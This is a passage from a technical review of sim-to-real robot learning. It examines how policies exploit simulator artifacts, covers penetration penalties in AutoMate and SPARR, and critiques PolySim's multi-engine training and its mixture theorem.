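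Another option is to remove the artifact from the simulator. *Midas* (2022) presents a simulator that prevents parts from overlapping. It can fit one beam into another with a margin below 0.1 millimeters, a task on which Bullet fails. This kind of simulation may be too slow for training. Narang and colleagues cite a related method that simulated a single nut and bolt at 1/350 of real-time speed. Their own simulator ran 1,024 nut-and-bolt pairs at a combined 1,219 times real time.

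### From one peg to a hundred assemblies

In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) applied the penetration penalty to 100 different pairs of parts. Most of the original computer models overlapped even when correctly assembled, so the team first moved the parts' surfaces apart to leave a 0.5-millimeter gap all around.

*IndustReal*'s training method, including its penalty, succeeded in 38% of simulated trials on average across the 100 assemblies. The new method raised this to 82% by also rewarding the robot for following demonstrated paths. For each demonstration, a simulated robot pulled the parts apart, and the program then reversed the robot's path. The reversed paths enter through the hole's opening, so rewarding them may also discourage shortcuts through the wall.

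*AutoMate* checks the penetration depth at every time step and applies a weight that reduces the reward for that step. But in its published formula, the weight does not apply to the success bonus, so a policy that pushed a part through the wall would lose some of its per-step reward and could still collect the full bonus. *IndustReal* applied the weight to the bonus too.

Separate policies for each of 20 assemblies succeeded in 86.5% of trials on the real robot and 90.7% in simulation. A single policy for all 20 succeeded in 84.5% on the real robot and 80.4% in simulation. The published training ranges again cover positions and observation errors, but not dynamics.

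The gap was much larger in *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026). From 100 assemblies, Guo and colleagues chose ten on which the policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation, then ran those policies on a robot with up to 1 millimeter of error in the target position. Judging from the reported improvement, the average success rate on the robot was about 70%. Choosing tasks by simulated success could favor policies that exploit the simulator, but Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in dynamics and errors in the estimated positions. They did not measure penetration.

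Their remedy is to continue learning on the real robot. The simulation-trained policy keeps running, and a second policy, which takes camera images and measured forces as input, adds a correction to each of its commands. The second policy starts from 20 successful runs of the first and trains for half an hour without human help. Success rates on the ten assemblies rose to between 95% and 100%.

Much of the original gap may have been unrelated to contact. On one assembly, Guo and colleagues also trained a correction that received the inaccurate target position instead of images. Both versions learned from real physics, but the one with images did 21% better when the researchers moved the hole. Seeing where the hole was evidently mattered as well as experiencing real contact.

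The method also needs a first policy that sometimes succeeds on the robot. If that policy could insert a part only by pushing it through the wall, it would produce no successful runs there for the second policy to learn from.

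## Training one humanoid policy in several physics engines

Engineers can penalize an artifact they know about, as Tang and colleagues did with overlapping parts, but not one that nobody has noticed. Another option is to train in several engines at once, in the hope that an artifact of one engine will be missing from the others.

Training one policy in several physics engines comes close to Jakobi's rule that every implementation aspect must vary. Recent randomization methods, by contrast, change the simulator's parameters, as Muratore and colleagues note.

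In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues propose training in several engines at once. They use the term *simulator inductive bias* for the modeling assumptions that determine how a simulator computes the next state from the current one. They argue that randomizing parameters only produces simulators close to the original, because the contact solver, time integrator and motor model stay the same.

### What no parameter setting can correct

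Let $T_0$ be the real robot's transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $T_\xi$ be the simulator's rule with parameters $\xi$. The structural error is the mismatch that remains at the best possible setting:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \sup_{s,a}\ W_1\big(T_0(\cdot\,|\,s,a),\,T_\xi(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\big)$$

$W_1$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. If both rules are deterministic, it is the distance between the two next states.

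Suppose a real block weighs 10 newtons and takes 6 newtons to start sliding but only 4 to keep sliding. A simulator with a single friction coefficient can match one of these forces but not both. Drawing the coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6 covers this range of forces, so the policy may well transfer. But in every draw, starting the block takes the same force as keeping it moving. A policy with memory could find the force that just keeps the block sliding and use it to restart the block after a stop. This would work in every draw but fail on the real floor.

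Cha and colleagues described the same limit in terms of torques and added that simulators often don't allow changes to contact softness during training. They kept one engine and applied random torques, while Lei and colleagues varied the engine.

### One policy, three engines

*PolySim* runs simulations in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis in parallel. Each engine runs as a separate process and sends its observations and rewards to a single training program, which uses them all to update one policy. A program called the router gives the engines the same robot, friction and contact settings, motor gains, gravity and time step as far as possible, and converts units so that a command means the same thing in each engine. The remaining differences, such as those in the contact solvers, provide the variation.

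An iteration with all three engines takes 5.0 seconds. That is slightly longer than the 4.7 seconds for Genesis alone, the slowest of the three, but more than double the 2.1 seconds for Isaac Gym alone.

The researchers trained policies to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid imitate 14 recorded human motions, then tested them in MuJoCo, a physics engine none of them had trained in. They left out parameter randomization to isolate the effect of the engines. An attempt failed if the average error in the positions of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a meter.

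| Training | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

The 52.8% improvement in MuJoCo reported in the abstract is a gain in percentage points over Isaac Sim, the weakest of the three engines. The gain over Isaac Gym, the strongest, is 6.4 points. Adding Isaac Sim to Genesis lowered success in MuJoCo from 12.1% to 10.0%.

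All these success rates are consistent with ten attempts at each of the 14 motions. If the researchers ran the tests that way, the 6.4-point gain is nine more successes in 140 attempts, which is about one standard error even if every attempt were independent. One motion improving from one success in ten to ten in ten would account for the whole gain.

The best evidence for joint training comes from the tests in Isaac Gym, where policies succeeded 14.3% of the time when trained in Isaac Sim, 4.3% when trained in Genesis, and 40.0% when trained in both. Success in Isaac Sim rose less, from 72.1% for policies trained in Genesis to 82.9% for those trained in Genesis and Isaac Gym. Joint training therefore seems to help in some simulators the policy wasn't trained in, though adding an engine doesn't reliably help in all of them.

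Training in the engines one after another worked less well. On five of the motions, it improved success in unfamiliar simulators by at most 4.9% over training in one engine, and it lowered success in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Once training moves to the last engine, every episode contains that engine's artifacts, and nothing discourages the policy from relying on them.

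### Parameter randomization on a single motion

Lei and colleagues compared their method with parameter randomization on one motion, labeled "Kobe". When tested in MuJoCo, policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim with randomized parameters each succeeded 10% of the time, while the policy trained in all three engines, including MuJoCo, succeeded every time. The policy trained in Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim together also succeeded only 10% of the time.

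Adding a second engine therefore didn't change the success rate on this motion, and all of the improvement came from adding Genesis as the third. Genesis and MuJoCo both use soft contact constraints, so Genesis may have helped because it resembles the test engine, rather than because three engines are more varied than two. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since training in Genesis alone produced success in only 12.1% of attempts across the 14 motions. A policy trained in Genesis with randomized parameters would be the natural comparison, but the published results for this motion don't include one.

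### Engines or settings?

The engines' contact rules do not seem to explain these results, because the two simulators that share a physics engine did not agree best. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim are both built on PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, but policies trained in Isaac Sim succeeded in only 14.3% of attempts in Isaac Gym, compared with 60.0% in Genesis. Policies trained in Genesis also did far better in Isaac Sim than in Isaac Gym.

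The two simulators may use different versions of PhysX or different solver settings. The mismatch could also come from something unrelated to contact, such as a default value. *SKooP* (2026) gives an example from legged robots. Isaac Gym sets the inertia of a motor's rotor to zero by default, and the same value in MuJoCo causes failure. The policies transferred when MuJoCo used a small positive value. Rotor inertia is an ordinary domain parameter that engineers could set correctly or randomize within one engine, even though the mismatch looks like a conflict between two engines.

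The same parameter values can produce different motion in different engines. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, warn that parameters identified for one simulator may not carry over to another, because the solvers use them differently. In *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), a model fitted in MuJoCo with soft contacts was given new contact and damping settings for PhysX. The router in *PolySim* may therefore leave the engines with different parameters as well as different rules, and the success rates don't separate the effects of the two.

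Other humanoid policies have kept most of their success rate when moved to a different engine. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained G1 policies in either MuJoCo or MotrixSim and tested each one in both engines, with one policy per task and training engine and 100 episodes in each test engine. Success stayed at 100% for walking, dancing and a flip off a wall. On a shuttle run, it fell from 100% to 92% in one direction of transfer and from 97% to 91% in the other. Changing engines also reduced precision, and the average joint position error on the wall flip rose by 33% and 44% in the two transfers.

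*GLoRI* (2026) moved a humanoid policy from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo, the same change that halved success in *PolySim*. The policy completed 97% of the motions it had trained on and 94% of new ones. The motions and training methods differ, so these results don't directly contradict the drop in *PolySim*, but they suggest that a policy trained in one engine can transfer much better than the *PolySim* baselines did, which leaves less for extra engines to improve. MotrixSim may also resemble MuJoCo more than PhysX does.

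The training method matters too. *ComplexMimic* (2026) moved policies from Isaac Gym to Isaac Lab, which also uses PhysX. Policies trained with three different methods succeeded in 55%, 61% and 77% of attempts in Isaac Lab, though some of that difference may already have existed in Isaac Gym.

### Testing the theorem

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that training in a mixture of engines leads to a smaller sim-to-real gap than training in any one of them. They define the gap $G_i$ of engine $i$ as the largest difference between simulated and real return over all policies under consideration, and bound it by

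$$G_i \le C\,\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \sup_{s,a} W_1\big(T_0(\cdot\,|\,s,a),\,T_i(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the engine's largest prediction error in any situation, and $C$ depends on the discount factor and on how quickly the expected return changes with the state. The mixture has the transition rule $T_w = \sum_i w_i T_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If a mixture's largest error is smaller than that of every single engine, its bound is also smaller.

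The proof assumes that such a mixture exists. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a picture in which reality lies between the engines, so that a point between them is closer to it. That picture is misleading for a robot that responds deterministically. Suppose a real foot stops at a certain point, one engine puts it 1 millimeter short and another 2 millimeters too far. The average of the two predictions is off by only half a millimeter. But a mixture doesn't average predictions. It picks one engine's prediction at random, so with equal weights the average error is 1.5 millimeters, which is worse than using the first engine alone. In general, if the real next state is $x$ and $\delta_x$ stands for certainty about it,

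$$W_1\Big(\delta_x,\ \sum_i w_i T_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\, W_1(\delta_x,\,T_i)$$

In any single situation, the mixture is no more accurate than the best engine for that situation. But if the engines are wrong in different situations, the mixture's largest error can still be smaller than that of any single engine. If one engine is off by 2 millimeters when a foot lands and exact when it pushes off, and another is the reverse, an equal mixture averages an error of 1 millimeter in both situations. The experiments don't measure whether PhysX, Genesis and MuJoCo complement each other in this way.

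Even if a good mixture exists, the theorem applies only to the best weights, and finding those requires knowing how the real robot moves. With other weights, a poor engine can make the mixture worse than the best engine alone. Besides a smaller upper bound, the last step of the proof needs some policy to come arbitrarily close to the bound for the best single engine, which Lei and colleagues assert without showing it for their engines. If an engine had a large error that never affected the return, its true gap would be far below its bound. The abstract claims only a tighter bound, which is justified under the assumption about mixtures.

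The rule $T_w$ also doesn't match how training works in *PolySim*. It picks an engine at every time step, whereas in *PolySim* each episode runs in one engine from start to finish. Suppose an exploit works in only one of three engines and needs ten consecutive steps there to succeed. It would succeed about once in 59,000 attempts if the engine were chosen at random at every step, but in a third of all episodes if each episode used one engine.

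Training therefore maximizes the average of the engines' returns. Applying the same bound to that average gives

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\, J_i(\pi) - J_0(\pi)\Big| \le C\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in engine $i$ and $J_0(\pi)$ its real return. The right side is an average of the single-engine bounds, so it can't be lower than the bound for the best engine. The theorem thus gives no reason to expect an improvement from the training that Lei and colleagues carried out.

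Training in several engines could also discourage exploits for a simpler reason, which the theorem leaves out. An exploit that fails in some engines has a lower average return, just as it does when it fails for some values of friction. Suppose the hypothetical robot's feet sink into the floor in only one of three engines, and episodes are divided evenly among them. The exploit then averages 70, while a gait that doesn't use it averages 100. But a policy that first tests the floor, and uses the exploit only where it works, averages 105. A policy that can recognize its engine could therefore keep an exploit for the episodes in which it works, even though the theorem's mixture would have made that almost impossible.

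### Artifacts that several engines share

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, so they probably share many contact artifacts. If the invented robot's artifact came from PhysX and the episodes were again divided evenly, it would appear in two thirds of them. The plain exploit would then average 100, the same as the honest gait, and the version that tests the floor would average 115. Training can therefore be less varied than the number of simulators suggests.

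Some artifacts can appear in every engine. A humanoid model made of rigid links has no flexing parts in any of them, and they all move time forward in steps. Switching engines also won't add a limit on the battery's current, like the one that slowed ANYmal's running, if nobody has modeled it.

The router can also create shared artifacts. It gives every engine the same motor gains and time step, so any error in those values appears in all of them. Aligning friction and time steps also produces the same contact gap in any two engines whose gap follows the earlier formula. Lei and colleagues have a good reason to align these settings, because otherwise the policy would face arbitrary differences unrelated to reality. But they would also have to randomize the aligned settings to keep a policy from depending on their exact values.

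The test in MuJoCo is stricter than the simulation optimization bias, which only compares simulators from the same distribution, but it still can't reveal an artifact that MuJoCo shares with the training engines. Lei and colleagues measured success and tracking errors, not overlap or contact energy, so the results don't show whether joint training removes exploits or mainly produces a policy that tolerates different motors and contacts. It would be useful to compare joint training with training in several copies of a single engine that have different solver settings and rotor inertias. If that worked as well as using three engines, the benefit would come from settings that engineers could randomize without a second engine.

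### The G1 on hardware

Lei and colleagues trained policies in several combinations of engines, ran them on a real G1 without further training, and report that all of them worked. Unlike the policies in the main simulated comparison, these were also trained with randomized parameters. The researchers didn't test a policy trained in a single engine on the robot, with or without randomized parameters. As with the Laikago, a simpler policy might have worked too, so the trials don't show what the extra engines contributed.

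Policies trained in a single engine do transfer to other real robots. *Kamino* (2026) introduces an engine for robots whose links form closed loops, and policies trained in it ran on two physical robots, BDX and Olaf. In simulation, the BDX policy performed about as well as the original controllers, which were trained in PhysX.

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison in *PolySim*, though the software for doing so is becoming easier to use. RoboVerse's *Cross-Simulator Support* describes an interface that runs the same code in MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis and other simulators. Lei and colleagues say that such interfaces make it easy to switch engines but had not been used to train one policy in several engines at once.

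### Engines in separate roles

More often, engineers train a policy in one engine and test it in another. In *Booster Lab* (2026), a trained humanoid policy runs first in MuJoCo and then in Webots, another robot simulator, before it runs on the robot. If it fails in either, the engineers can change the training motions, the randomization ranges or the simulator's settings and train again. These tests can catch a policy that exploits artifacts of the training engine. But if the engineers keep revising until the policy passes, they are using the test engines to select it, so those engines are less useful as independent tests.

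Morgenstein and colleagues trained a policy for Apollo, a large humanoid, in two stages. The first policy learned to walk in Isaac Lab with an idealized robot that had no joint friction, delay, or limits on torque and speed. During this training, a second network learned to predict the robot's next joint positions, body pose and foot contacts. They then trained a new policy in MuJoCo, using a detailed model checked against the hardware, and rewarded it for matching those predictions. This second policy ran on the real robot without further training.

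They started with an idealized robot because heavy robots are hard to train. If a robot becomes $c$ times larger in every direction, the joint stiffness needed to hold it up grows as $c^4$, but the available torque grows only as $c^3$. In a robot twice the size, the random commands that reinforcement learning uses to explore reach the torque limits more easily, so the robot learns little from them.

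The first policy can freely exploit Isaac Lab, whose simulated motors have many artifacts. The second can only copy movements that the MuJoCo robot can carry out, so an exploit that needs unlimited torque should disappear. The second policy can still exploit MuJoCo's own artifacts. Morgenstein and colleagues present a single case without a comparison, so the benefit of the first stage is unclear. Their claim that better measurement has replaced wide randomization in practice seems too strong, since Lei and colleagues added randomized parameters before they used the real G1.

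### Learned corrections

Recordings of the real robot can correct an error that all engines share, which another engine can't do. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* models the motors with a network trained on joint data recorded while a policy ran on the robot. The network predicts torque from recent joint positions and speeds. Cha and colleagues point out that this approach may need torque sensors that a robot lacks, or a policy that already works well enough to produce useful recordings.

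A simulator that predicts more accurately isn't necessarily better for training. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* trained new versions of its learned simulator on up to 6 million steps from a physics engine. One version predicted new data from that engine more accurately than the published simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. The published walking policy walked in the published simulator but not in the more accurate one. In the simulator trained on all the data, the policy fell in 15.5% of episodes and followed commands only 31% as well as in the physics engine. Doubling the simulator's training raised command following to 49%, but the policy then fell in 26.6% of episodes. New policies trained in these simulators didn't walk either. Training had used only a tenth to a fifth of the data once, so much longer training might give a different result.

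A simulator with low average prediction error can still be wrong in rare states, and a policy may spend much of its time in those states. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore trains a data-collecting policy alongside the simulator and a critic network. This policy looks for data that make the simulator robust instead of data with high reward. New policies trained only in the resulting simulator came close to the best possible return in the true environment on all four control tasks. They also lost much less in transfer than policies trained in a simulator whose data came from reward-seeking behavior.
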